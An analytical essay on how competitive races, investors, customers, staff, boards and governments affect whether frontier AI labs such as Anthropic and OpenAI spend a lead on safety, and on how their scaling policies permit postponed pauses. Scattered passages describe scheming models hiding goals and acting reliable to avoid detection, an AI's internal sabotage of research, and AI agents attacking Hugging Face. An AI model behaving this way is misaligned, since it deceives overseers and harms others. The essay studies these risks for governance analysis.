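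A leader can gain very little by racing immediately instead of waiting. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the leader starts slightly ahead of a rival that will never slow down. Racing immediately is worth 0.3448 to the leader, while waiting for the rival to catch up and then racing is worth 0.3396, or 1.5% less. A firm that cares only about its own profits would therefore race immediately, although caring even slightly about the harm to everyone else would be enough to make it wait.

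Fudenberg and Koh also reverse Armstrong's conclusion that a larger lead lets the leader be more careful about safety. In their model, a larger lead makes the leader less willing to wait for its rival, because waiting would mean giving up more profit. The leader also keeps racing if its capability is already far beyond what safety knowledge can handle, since safety would take too long to catch up. A lab that planned to build dangerous systems first and pause afterwards might therefore not pause.

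### When cheaper safety raises the risk

In Armstrong's model, better safety techniques help in any race. If each unit of safety slowed a team down half as much, the leader could adopt twice as much of it, and its safety at enmity 1 would rise from 0.2 to 0.4.

But Armstrong's teams can't respond by building something more dangerous. Stafford and his co-authors allow this, and find that it can cancel or even reverse the benefit of safety research when competitors aren't yet using the riskiest technology. Suppose a lab can build a cautious system with a 50% chance of winning and a 5% risk of disaster, or a powerful one with a 70% chance of winning and a 40% risk. If the lab values only its own safe victory, it builds the cautious system, which gives it a 47.5% chance of winning safely, compared with 42% for the powerful one. Now suppose researchers halve the powerful system's risk to 20%.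 Its chance of winning safely rises to 56%, so the lab switches to it, and the risk the lab takes rises from 5% to 20%. The researchers would have to get the powerful system's risk below 5% to make anyone safer than before.

In Gan's model, labs respond to better safety by moving faster, but this cancels only part of the benefit. If safety research became 25% more productive and the labs kept their old speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. Because the labs speed up, it falls only to 66%. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain. A leader that publishes an inexpensive alignment method may therefore do less good than it hopes, but the method is likely to backfire only if it makes a much more dangerous system attractive to somebody.

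### When better information raises the risk

In Armstrong's model, information is dangerous because the leader can learn from it that its rival is close behind. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that this harm outweighs the benefit only in very decisive races. In other races, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge, because competitors who learn that they are far apart compete less. But for labs only weeks apart, publishing accurate capability scores could reveal the kind of close race in which the leader drops its precautions.

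Information about what a rival is doing can instead help sustain pacing. Suppose two firms are pacing at half speed and each can hide its new models for four months, about as long as Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos. One of them could secretly go to full speed and gain a lead equal to two months of full-speed progress before the other noticed. Fudenberg and Koh find that, at intermediate levels of risk, pacing lasts only if this hidden period is short enough. They suggest that embedded evaluators could shorten it by reporting on models inside the labs.

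*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) shows that even this sort of openness can do harm in a model where a firm that stops can never restart. Each firm is unsure whether its rival is a reckless type that never stops. If they trust each other very little, both race until disaster strikes. With moderate trust, each may be willing to stop immediately but would rather wait until it sees that its rival has stopped. Faster detection makes that wait less risky, so it can lead both firms to keep going. Stopping first becomes the better choice only when detection is faster still, because the rival will then see the stop and follow almost at once.

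## How investors, customers, staff and governments push a leading lab

A lab's chief executive needs money from investors, revenue from customers and work from researchers, and has to stay on reasonable terms with the government. Each of these groups can make it harder to spend a lead on alignment, and each can sometimes make it easier. Race models leave out these pressures because they treat each lab as a single decision-maker that answers only to itself.

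The best evidence comes from Anthropic's prospectus, a long account of its finances and risks that it had to publish before selling shares to the public in November 2026. OpenAI has put off its share sale until 2027, so outsiders know much less about the pressures on it.

### Investors

A lab that delays its next model also delays the revenue from it. *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) reports that Anthropic wrote in a draft of its prospectus that new models drive its customers' usage, and therefore its revenue. Anthropic also called a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases inherent to staying at the frontier. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old.

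Anthropic's revenue from July to September 2026 was $16.96 billion, 47% more than in the previous quarter, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), which draws on an amended prospectus filed on 2 November. By a rough calculation, if a six-week delay pushed that growth back by six weeks, revenue would run about 16% below its previous path, or $2.8 billion lower in a quarter of that size. The loss would be smaller if much of the growth came from new customers for existing models, and larger if customers used the gap to move to a rival.

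Anthropic's computing contracts make slow growth financially risky. The company has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with $69.8 billion due within 12 months. Yeni Şafak gives a lower figure of at least $417 billion, which excludes contracts that Anthropic could cancel or has only planned. One agreement, with SpaceX, will cost about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. Much of the computing bill is fixed, but customers pay for what they use. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports Anthropic's warning that slower growth could therefore leave it short of cash and more likely to default.

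These contracts alone don't make a pause expensive, because Anthropic would owe the same money whether or not it trained a new model, and it could use the chips to serve customers or do safety research. It held $131.8 billion in cash at the end of September, expected about $79.4 billion from the public share sale and raised another $26 billion privately from chip and cloud companies. The total of about $237 billion is more than three times what it must pay over the next year. That would cover a pause of several months, but with commitments this large Anthropic could not afford to fall behind for several years.

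Investors have tolerated short delays so far. In April, when Anthropic was worth about $380 billion, Fortune (2026) suggested that withholding Claude Mythos could pay off for the company in the long run. In May, investors put in another $65 billion at a valuation close to $1 trillion, and Fortune (2026) described their demand as relentless. In October, Anthropic disclosed in its IPO prospectus that it had delayed pretraining a new model by more than a month to protect it from theft. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that Anthropic told investors such pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind its competitors. Investors still paid $83 a share in the IPO, above the $70 to $78 that Anthropic had first proposed, and trading opened at $111.50.

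Investors knew about Anthropic's delay of more than a month and still invested. This doesn't prove that they reward caution, because Anthropic's revenue was growing extraordinarily fast and they might have paid more for a company that never paused.

Investors seem to have liked the idea of a general slowdown less. AI shares fell sharply after Amodei called in September for the whole industry to slow down, according to the Swedish business site Dagens PS's *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller*. A slowdown at every lab would reduce expected sales of chips and computing power as well as AI, whereas a delay at one lab might just send its customers to competitors. Estimates of Anthropic's value also fell from $2 trillion in mid-August to about $1.5 trillion in late October, but the company's growth slowed over the same period, so the call for restraint may have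 had little to do with the drop.

Some evidence of pressure from investors rests on unnamed sources. A week after Amodei's call, The Straits Times' *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026) cited three people who said that Anthropic was considering a new model to counter OpenAI's momentum before the share sale. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 a few days later, so only the motive is in doubt. According to Dagens PS, Anthropic explained that Amodei was talking about future models that could fully automate AI research.

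Investors can also move their money to a rival. When Anthropic took its first formal step towards a listing in June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) warned that the company's lead "could be fleeting", partly because Google planned to raise $80 billion for its own AI expansion. In September, OpenAI's Sam Altman called it an "ill-advised moment to go public" because of safety concerns. Hindustan Times' *Should Anthropic press pause on a potential $2trn IPO?* treats his remark partly as a dig at Anthropic, since OpenAI had already indicated that it probably wouldn't be ready to list in 2026.

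The strongest financial reason for caution is the danger of a serious accident. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports Anthropic's warning that an incident involving any lab's AI could bring public backlash and sweeping regulation. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company also said the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe. But a careful lab can prevent only its own accidents. If a rival causes the backlash, the careful lab suffers too, and may regret not having used the time to earn more revenue.

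Shareholders also can't lose more than they invested, so a disaster that did a hundred times Anthropic's value in damage would cost them no more than an ordinary bankruptcy. Even so, selfish shareholders who believed the forecasts behind *AI 2040* would want the company to slow down. Lifland thinks that spending some of the lead would raise the chance of avoiding an AI takeover from 25% to 40%. If a takeover would make shares worthless, a shareholder who credited the whole improvement to the slowdown should accept it even if it made the company worth 37% less in the outcomes where takeover is avoided, because a 40% chance of $63 is worth slightly more than a 25% chance of $100.

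Investors aren't demanding anything like this. Presumably most think the risk is much lower, plan to sell before it becomes serious, or expect another lab to cause the disaster if Anthropic doesn't. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi jokes that if AI killed everyone, Anthropic's shares and bonds would perform identically.

Some of the largest investors are also competitors. Google and Amazon each own more than $100 billion of Anthropic at the price of the share sale, and both sell it computing power. In Armstrong's race model, Google's stake would lower its enmity towards Anthropic, since Google would profit if Anthropic won. That could make Google a little less eager to overtake Anthropic if Anthropic paused while in the lead. The effect is probably small, because Google would profit far more from winning itself.

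### Customers

Companies that use AI for valuable work will pay a good deal more for the best model. Yeni Şafak reports that freely downloadable models' share of text traffic on Vercel, a platform for software developers, rose from 13% in April 2026 to more than half in August. Nearly two-thirds of spending there still went to Anthropic.

Those customers can leave quickly. Two of them provided nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in 2025 and had no long contracts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* puts their share at about a fifth in 2026 and says many people believe they are SpaceX and Microsoft, though Anthropic hasn't named them. thezvi attributes part of the company's slower growth that summer to customers who disliked several of its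 models and were impressed by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

A lab that stopped improving its products would lose revenue even if no customer left, because prices for a given level of ability fall quickly as rivals catch up. OpenAI cut its prices by 80% in July 2026, and Anthropic cut the price of its Opus models by 20% in September.

Customers want reliable models, and some alignment work makes models more reliable. Nearly 12,000 organizations now spend at least $100,000 a year with Anthropic, up from fewer than 1,000 a year earlier, according to CNA's *Anthropic points to AI dangers, soaring sales in IPO filing*. Many use Claude to write software or do office work inside their own systems, where its mistakes cost them money. They would pay for a model that didn't invent sources, obey malicious instructions hidden in a web page or claim to have finished a task it had abandoned. Chen and colleagues'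 agents worked on several failures of this kind. A lab that cared only about sales would still do much of this work.

The alignment work that matters most for preventing takeover is harder to sell. Windows on Theory's *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, an essay by a researcher at OpenAI, distinguishes the misbehaviour of today's models from scheming. Today's models usually fail in ways related to the task. They may cut corners, follow an instruction too literally, or break a rule to finish. A scheming model's hidden goal need not be related to the task. A customer will notice if a spreadsheet's totals are wrong, but not if the spreadsheet is perfect and the model is waiting for a better opportunity to pursue its hidden goal. A scheming model might even look more reliable, since it would have a reason to avoid small mistakes that could attract attention.

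There is therefore no immediate buyer for tests that detect scheming, deliberately misaligned models that researchers can practise on, or a careful plan for handing research over to AI. The essay describes a similar problem in computer security. New features bring in money directly, while a security flaw costs the developer nothing until someone exploits it, and even then other people often bear the losses. Customers may also resent safeguards that block legitimate requests, and move to a rival whose model refuses less often.

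Customers have even less influence over models that only the lab itself uses, such as Agent-4 at the time of its sabotage. Anthropic says that its AI writes much of its code and increasingly does its research, including safety research, and that misaligned models could undermine that work. As the user of these models, Anthropic has a commercial reason to stop any sabotage it can detect, since sabotaged research wastes time and chips. But that commercial reason gives it little incentive to investigate a model whose work looks excellent.

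The possibility of having to recall a model encourages labs to be cautious before releasing it. Anthropic told investors that it might discover a model's abilities only after deploying it, and then have to "withdraw, retrain, or modify" it at significant expense. A few weeks of extra testing could cost less than that, though testing before a release need not slow development.

### Staff

Frontier labs need a small number of people who are very hard to replace. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September 2026, and thezvi calculates that its revenue over the previous year was more than $6.6 million per employee. If a few hundred of its best researchers refused to build the next model until the company understood the current one, its executives would find it hard to go ahead.

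OpenAI's staff showed in November 2023 how much power employees can have over a lab. After the board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, nearly all the employees threatened to leave, and he was back within days. Many of them stood to make a lot of money from a planned sale of their shares. As this case shows, staff influence doesn't always favour caution.

In September 2026, staff at Anthropic and OpenAI pushed for caution. Axios reported that Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned because he thought his company and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly supported him. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10% and said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough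 to continue "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer".

Amodei called for a slowdown four days after Coxon resigned. His stated reasons were AI's growing ability to build better AI and several recent hacks by AI agents, so the resignation may have made little difference. But executives would find it awkward to dismiss such warnings as uninformed when their own senior researchers agree with them.

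A resignation can also make a lab less cautious. The person who leaves can no longer object in meetings, and a replacement may have fewer doubts. Hubinger stayed and said he believed Anthropic was trying its best. A researcher who stays could still refuse particular work or ask to move to a safety team. According to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, Anthropic moved more than 100 technical staff to safety projects in late 2026. Many came from the teams that train new models and run them efficiently, so moving them took more away from capability work than hiring the same number of safety specialists would have.

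Competition for researchers can push a lab both to keep advancing and to take safety seriously. People who want to work on the most capable systems may leave a lab that stops building them, and other American labs would be glad to hire them. A reputation for taking safety seriously can also attract people, and keep those who might otherwise follow Coxon. At Anthropic, however, even researchers who are terrified of AI may want the company to stay ahead rather than slow down. According to CNA, the dominant belief among Anthropic's researchers is that AI must be developed by safe hands, or China could gain the edge and misuse it.

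The public share sale gave employees another reason to care about speed. Most existing shareholders have to wait up to 180 days after the November 2026 listing before they can sell all their shares, and the founders have to wait up to a year. Employees other than founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day. Anyone at Anthropic who argued for a long pause in early 2027 would risk their own wealth just before they could sell their remaining shares. Some employees have pledged shares to charity, but they also want the price to be high when the charity sells.

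### Boards and trusts

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to resist this kind of pressure. Its five trustees have no financial stake in the company. They can elect and remove four of its seven directors, according to The Tech Portal and IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. Kingston, a business ethics professor who has followed the Trust, notes that directors it appointed have made up a majority of the board since April 2026. The trustees can't order a pause themselves, but they could choose directors who would order one or replace a chief executive who refused.

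The seven founders hold a single special share that gives them 50.1% of the votes on most matters that go to shareholders, so investors who bought shares in November can't outvote them. thezvi reads the prospectus as also letting the founders and employees together overrule the Trust. He thinks the Trust looks like a good body for corporate governance but not for AI safety.

Anthropic's founders could therefore spend its lead even if the stock market objected. When the company listed, Amodei promised that it would take as long as necessary to make its systems safe and would "not bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The voting rules make that promise more believable than it would be from the head of an ordinary public company, but they give little protection if the founders want to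 race. The founders' special share lapses only after the group that holds it has included fewer than three of them for 90 days in a row and another 450 days have then passed. That total of nearly 18 months is longer than the whole takeoff in the AI 2040 forecast.

There is no public sign that the Trust has ever used its powers to slow development. Amodei, rather than the Trust, announced the delay to pretraining, and he said that no particular incident had prompted it. itbb's *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* asks who at a public Anthropic would have the authority to stop work on its next model, and whether anyone outside would notice if they used it. The founders clearly have that authority. Outsiders might learn of a long pause from a prospectus or an essay, but they would see no sign of a decision by the trustees not to ask for one.

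OpenAI's equivalent is a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, which has had the power to appoint and remove the company's directors since a restructuring in October 2025. Nearly the same people, including Altman, sat on both boards at the time, so the Foundation was not a very independent check. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can stop the company from releasing a model. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, declined to tell the Associated Press in November 2025 whether it had ever done so.

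OpenAI held back a model in September 2026 after it did poorly in safety tests. The Los Angeles Times reported this as the company's decision, so it is unclear whether the committee pressed for it. The committee has power only over releases, so the Foundation would have to go through the company's directors to get a pause in development.

### Governments

American officials have told the labs that they must stay ahead of China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September 2026 that the United States couldn't pause "because the Chinese won't pause", and that if China pulled ahead, "nothing else matters". His argument is about the country as a whole, so it doesn't require every American lab to go at full speed. The leading lab could pause for two months and let another American company take first place without China gaining anything. But an official who thinks of AI as a national race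 may not welcome a pause by the country's best lab, even if the lab in second place is also American.

A lab that defies the government can suffer for it, as Anthropic did in 2026. It refused to let the Pentagon use its models for every lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February, President Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Pentagon later labelled the company a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but a divided appeals court upheld the label in September, and the company has asked the full court to rehear the case.

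The dispute was about how the government could use existing models, and Anthropic wasn't trying to slow down. Still, other executives could conclude that resisting officials is expensive. Anthropic told investors that the fight might lead customers to delay or abandon purchases, and that its public positions on AI safety could bring political backlash. So far the commercial damage looks small. Anthropic's sales reached $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, up from $787 million a year earlier, even though federal agencies had orders to stop using its products.

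A leading lab can therefore survive losing the government as a customer. The government's other powers are more worrying, since officials can restrict a lab's products or support its rivals. Nolan lists nationalization among the political risks in Anthropic's prospectus. If executives expect the government to take control of a lab that gives up America's lead, they may not think a long pause is really their choice.

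Governments also want AI systems they can depend on, and this can favour alignment work. The Windows on Theory essay argues that soldiers and intelligence officers need models that follow clear, predictable rules. It also predicts strong pressure to give these users versions that refuse fewer requests. A military customer might therefore pay a lab to make its models more obedient without caring much whether the lab had checked them for hidden goals.

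Officials sometimes press for caution. itbb writes that the federal government ordered Anthropic to suspend its two most powerful models on 12 June 2026. But itbb points out that withdrawing a lab's latest model is different from pausing work on the next one.

Fear of theft gives officials a better reason to accept a development delay, because a stolen model would help China too. In October, Anthropic told investors its pretraining delay was needed to guard its models against theft. A month later, Amodei gave better alignment as a second purpose. Someone who shared Bessent's view of China could support the first purpose without worrying about misaligned AI, and the lab could use the same weeks for both.

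### What a larger lead changes

Commercial pressure against a short pause should ease as a lab's lead grows. A lab two months ahead that paused for three months would spend the last month selling the second-best model, and its largest customers could leave immediately. A lab eight months ahead would still have the best model when it resumed work. Both labs would owe the same amount for computing power, but the one with the longer lead would be better able to pay.

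Giving up the whole lead is different, because investors who had paid for an eight-month lead would lose much more than investors who had paid for a two-month one. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, this effect makes a leader less willing to wait for its rival. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* notes that Anthropic was worth around $4 billion when it promised in 2023 to pause if its models became too dangerous. By the spring of 2026, soon after it dropped that promise, it was worth nearly a hundred times as much. The timing doesn't prove that Anthropic dropped the promise because of money, but a company with more to lose has more reason to avoid binding itself.

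Employees who worry about safety would have a stronger case at a lab with a long lead, since their colleagues could no longer say that a careless rival was about to overtake it. How worried they were would depend more on what the models were doing than on the size of the lead. The lead would affect the value of their shares, and the powers of the founders and the Trust, only through the share price, if at all.

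Pressure from Washington depends on the lab's lead over China. If the leader's lead over OpenAI grew from two months to four while China remained eight months behind, Bessent's argument would be just as strong. A longer lead over China should weaken it, though officials might instead come to see that lead as a national asset that no company had the right to spend. They would certainly have more reason to worry about theft, because a thief who was further behind would gain more from the leader's model. A leader that wanted government support for a pause would probably do best to ask for time to secure its models.

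## Why a lab may keep postponing, and what its written policies require

A lab could have the money, the votes and a sincere intention to pause before its AI became dangerous, and still never pause. Each time its executives considered pausing, they could have a sensible reason to put it off until the next model.

### How a plan to pause slips

Capability usually grows in such small steps that no single one gives a lab a clear reason to stop. Suppose a lab will use any new model that adds no more than one percentage point to the estimated risk of catastrophe. If its first model carries a 1% risk, its thirteenth could carry 13%. The executives would have approved each one-point increase, though they would have refused to go from 1% to 13% in one step.

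It can be just as hard to tell whether a model has crossed a real threshold. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) decided that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research. The company admitted that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than it would have liked.

Warnings about misalignment are rarely conclusive. Suppose a lab thinks there is a 10% chance that its new model is scheming, and then a test flags the model. The test flags 90% of scheming models, but also 30% of honest ones. Out of 100 such models, it would flag 9 of the 10 schemers and 27 of the 90 honest models, so a flagged model has a 25% chance of being a schemer. Executives who would stop only if scheming was more likely than not would carry on, while those who wanted strong evidence of safety would stop.

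The people who choose between those standards usually benefit from continuing, which can affect their choice even if they are honest. Suppose the safety team adjusts and retests the flagged model, and a scheming model has a 20% chance of passing each time. By the fifth attempt, there is a 67% chance that it has passed at least once. The lab may then sincerely believe that its last adjustment solved the problem.

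Ordinary procrastination could delay a pause even if the evidence for pausing were clear. Suppose a pause would cost the lab 10 units of profit whenever it took place, and each month of delay added 1 unit of expected harm, so that pausing now would be better than pausing next month. If executives feel an immediate loss 20% more keenly than a future one, pausing now feels like losing 12 units and pausing next month feels like losing 11. They plan to pause next month, but then they face the same comparison again. After a year, the delay has added 12 units of expected harm, more than the pause would have cost.

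Labs have good reasons to pause late, which makes procrastination harder to recognize. Until the time comes to pause, a lab that is waiting for its safety research to become more productive looks the same as one that will never pause, and its own executives may not know whether it will.

Some labs may also be relying on pauses that happen by themselves. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, thezvi quotes the policy analyst Samuel Hammond, who argues that because humans work slowly, there has always been time between models for researchers to study each one. Those gaps could disappear once AI does all the research. Hammond extrapolated from release dates to a new frontier model roughly every day by January 2027, though he wasn't sure daily releases would make sense.

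### The argument that the safer lab should lead

Executives can also defend postponement on safety grounds. If a careful lab pauses, a less careful one may overtake it, so it might be safer for the careful lab to stay in front.

Amodei denies that Anthropic's strategy is to rush to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He expects a responsible leader to raise its rivals' standards, partly through recruitment. He asks recruits who join Anthropic because of a particular practice to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He also argues that authoritarian states must not build AI first. But he concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

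Whether the argument justifies carrying on depends on how likely a pause is to cost the lab its lead. Suppose a lab believes that things have a 60% chance of going well if it leads at full speed, 70% if it pauses and still leads, and 40% if its rival leads. It should pause if

chance of losing the lead < (70 − 60) ÷ (70 − 40) = 1/3

A lab that is three months ahead and wants to pause for one month should easily pass this test, unless it is very unsure of its lead. A lab that is two weeks ahead would fail it.

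The argument also holds only if the lab is much safer than its rival. If the rival's chance were 55% instead of 40%, the lab should pause even if it were almost two-thirds likely to lose its lead. A lab that never uses its lead can't cite the extra time for checking as a reason to trust it, so it would have to be safer in some other way, perhaps by monitoring its models better while working at full speed.

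Every lab can use the same argument, but they can't all be right. Suppose two labs are equally careful, and whichever one leads, the chance of a good outcome is 50% at full speed and 60% after a pause. Each lab wrongly thinks it is the safer one and uses the figures in the formula. A leader with an even chance of losing its lead by pausing would therefore refuse to pause. But pausing would have raised the chance of a good outcome from 50% to 55%, the average of 60% if it kept its lead and 50% if it lost it. If the other lab later took the lead, it would refuse for the same reason.

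A lab that accepts this argument for its current model can accept it again for every model until the handoff, when it is too late for people to do their own checking. A rival that is close behind today will probably still be close behind next year, and the prospect of someone else controlling AI becomes more alarming as AI becomes more powerful.

To avoid postponing indefinitely, a lab has to say what would make it stop. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it couldn't build AI safely. thezvi objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he thinks he would find this out in time.

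Critics also doubt that a careful leader makes the race safer overall. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that several prominent safety researchers broke with Anthropic in 2026, and that some accused it of pushing the whole industry closer to recursive self-improvement. If they are right, a pause by Anthropic would slow its rivals too.

Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher whom thezvi quotes, thinks the danger is already so great that nobody at a frontier lab should be doing capability research. He also denies that the labs are in a prisoner's dilemma, arguing that each one that stops makes it easier for others to stop. In August 2026, thezvi wasn't ready to agree but was much less sure than he had been two weeks earlier. Labs sometimes copy one another's safety practices, but this is weak evidence that a rival would copy a long pause,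 because the practices copied so far have been much less demanding.

### Anthropic's "significant lead"

A lab that expects to be tempted to keep going can write down in advance what would make it stop. Anthropic did this in September 2023 with its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first policy of its kind. Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its safety procedures couldn't keep up. It dropped that promise in version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Senator Bernie Sanders quoted the dropped promise back to Amodei that summer.

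Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, contains a narrower promise that applies when Anthropic has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. Anthropic must then make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. It will delay development and deployment for as long as this takes, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

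Anthropic's policy doesn't say how long a significant lead is. Anthropic needs clear evidence about its rivals before it has to delay anything, but it can resume as soon as it stops believing that its lead is significant. Since labs hide their best models from one another, Anthropic will rarely have clear evidence and will easily find reasons to doubt its lead.

A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic will also consider the threshold met if the pace of AI progress has doubled, plausibly because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further. Doubling means two years' growth in one, so if a normal year multiplied the effective scale of AI models by 9, a doubled year would have to multiply it by 81.

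In July, Anthropic clarified that it would not treat the threshold as crossed if overall progress was steady or slowing, even if progress would have been much slower without AI. It reasoned that such progress might continue at the same pace instead of accelerating.

Anthropic could reasonably conclude that it hasn't reached the threshold in its policy, though it is judging its own case. METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, which looks close to the threshold. But METR measured the models' performance on well-specified tasks, whereas the policy refers to AI capabilities as a whole and compares the pace with the fastest sustained progress Anthropic has seen without much help from AI. Amodei wrote that AI could become capable of building its successors by itself "in the near future", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO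 Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

The policy's second promise to delay applies when every competitor with a highly capable model has strong safety measures. Anthropic must then match those measures before it continues. A single rival near the frontier without such measures would cancel the promise. Tech Trenches made the same complaint about an earlier Anthropic pledge to slow down if everyone else did, calling it "a pledge that never has to be kept".

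Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too. That leaves its executives free to do more than the policy requires, but a lab could strongly consider a pause every month and postpone it each time.

### Who can hold Anthropic to its policy

Amodei and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, decide whether the risk is acceptable. But if they rely heavily on the argument that rivals would create much of the danger anyway, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must explicitly approve their report. This requirement could be a real check on the argument that the safer lab should lead, because the trustees have no financial stake in the company. The trustees would still depend largely on Anthropic for information about its rivals.

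Anthropic's employees can report violations anonymously, and an outside reviewer checks about once a year whether the company followed its own procedures, but not whether its decisions were good. The company must also get an outside opinion on a risk report if the report covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out important information.

Nobody outside Anthropic can order it to keep its promise to delay. California's AI safety law, SB 53, lets the state fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating the safety framework it publishes under that law. Anthropic's framework is a separate document from the policy that contains the promise, and thezvi takes this as a sign that labs will write one policy for the law and another "for real".

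Anthropic can also change the policy with its board's approval, after consulting the Trust, and can publish the new version on the day it takes effect. It published five new versions between February and July 2026. Some changes made the policy stricter. In April, for example, the Trust gained the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers.

### Why Anthropic made its promise conditional

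Anthropic's main reason is that the danger to the world depends on what every developer does. It says that if it stopped while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and it would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an Anthropic executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

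This turns the argument that the safer lab should lead into a policy. The argument is a reasonable objection to stopping for years, but it is less convincing against a short pause by a lab with a longer lead, which is presumably why Anthropic retained a promise covering that case.

Anthropic also argued that its old policy rewarded self-deception. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could have forced it to adopt expensive safeguards or even pause. The new policy weakens this incentive but doesn't remove it. Anthropic must now publish its reasoning about risk whether or not it pauses, but it might still have to pause if it admitted having both a highly capable model and a significant lead.

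thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that people relied on the original promise and that Anthropic broke it. He credits the company with admitting this before the promise came due, but thinks that labs and governments will now find it harder to trust one another. Anthropic's own view of the old policy is mixed. The policy helped persuade OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write policies of their own and pushed Anthropic to build better safeguards, but it didn't produce agreement about how dangerous particular models were.

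Anthropic had dropped a smaller promise before. In 2023 it committed to define its fourth level of safeguards by the time its models reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* found that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 at the third level in May 2025 without everything it had promised for the fourth. Anthropic replied that an October 2024 revision had made the original policy outdated. It also pointed out that it had described which capabilities would require the fourth level, though it hadn't produced the detailed tests for warning signs. Changing a policy as the science improves can be sensible, but a company can also use this freedom to remove a commitment just as it starts to matter.

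### OpenAI's Critical threshold

In its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI promised that if a model reached the "Critical" level in biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, or AI that improves itself, the company would halt further development until it had strong enough safeguards. The halt would apply to work inside the company as well as to releases. The rule doesn't mention a lead over other labs. OpenAI's leaders make the decision with advice from an internal safety group, and a committee of the board oversees them.

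One sign that AI self-improvement has reached the framework's Critical level is that AI produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. A lab with a three-month lead could lose that lead before it could confirm that AI had reached that level. The framework also lists an earlier sign, an AI agent that is better at research than any human scientist.

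After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, it was unclear whether they had crossed the framework's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. An expert quoted in Fortune (2026) thought that, on a plain reading, they had, since they had worked independently over a weekend and combined several previously unknown software flaws. But the framework required a model to find flaws "of all severity levels", so this reading could be disputed. OpenAI didn't tell Fortune whether it thought the models had crossed the threshold.

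In August, OpenAI applied a stricter standard of proof to another model, Astra. It announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, and increased its precautions without waiting for certainty. thezvi approved but noted that OpenAI was not interested in a long pause and that Altman still intended to release Astra soon. The framework allowed the release if OpenAI judged the safeguards good enough. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 text, had already said it was "very unclear" how much assurance the safeguards against misuse had to provide.

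Later that month, OpenAI said it was rewriting the whole framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) mentions the growing risks of developing and testing models inside the company. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* describes the old framework as the document OpenAI used to decide whether a model was too dangerous to release. That decision comes too late to prevent harm inside the company, as with Agent-4.

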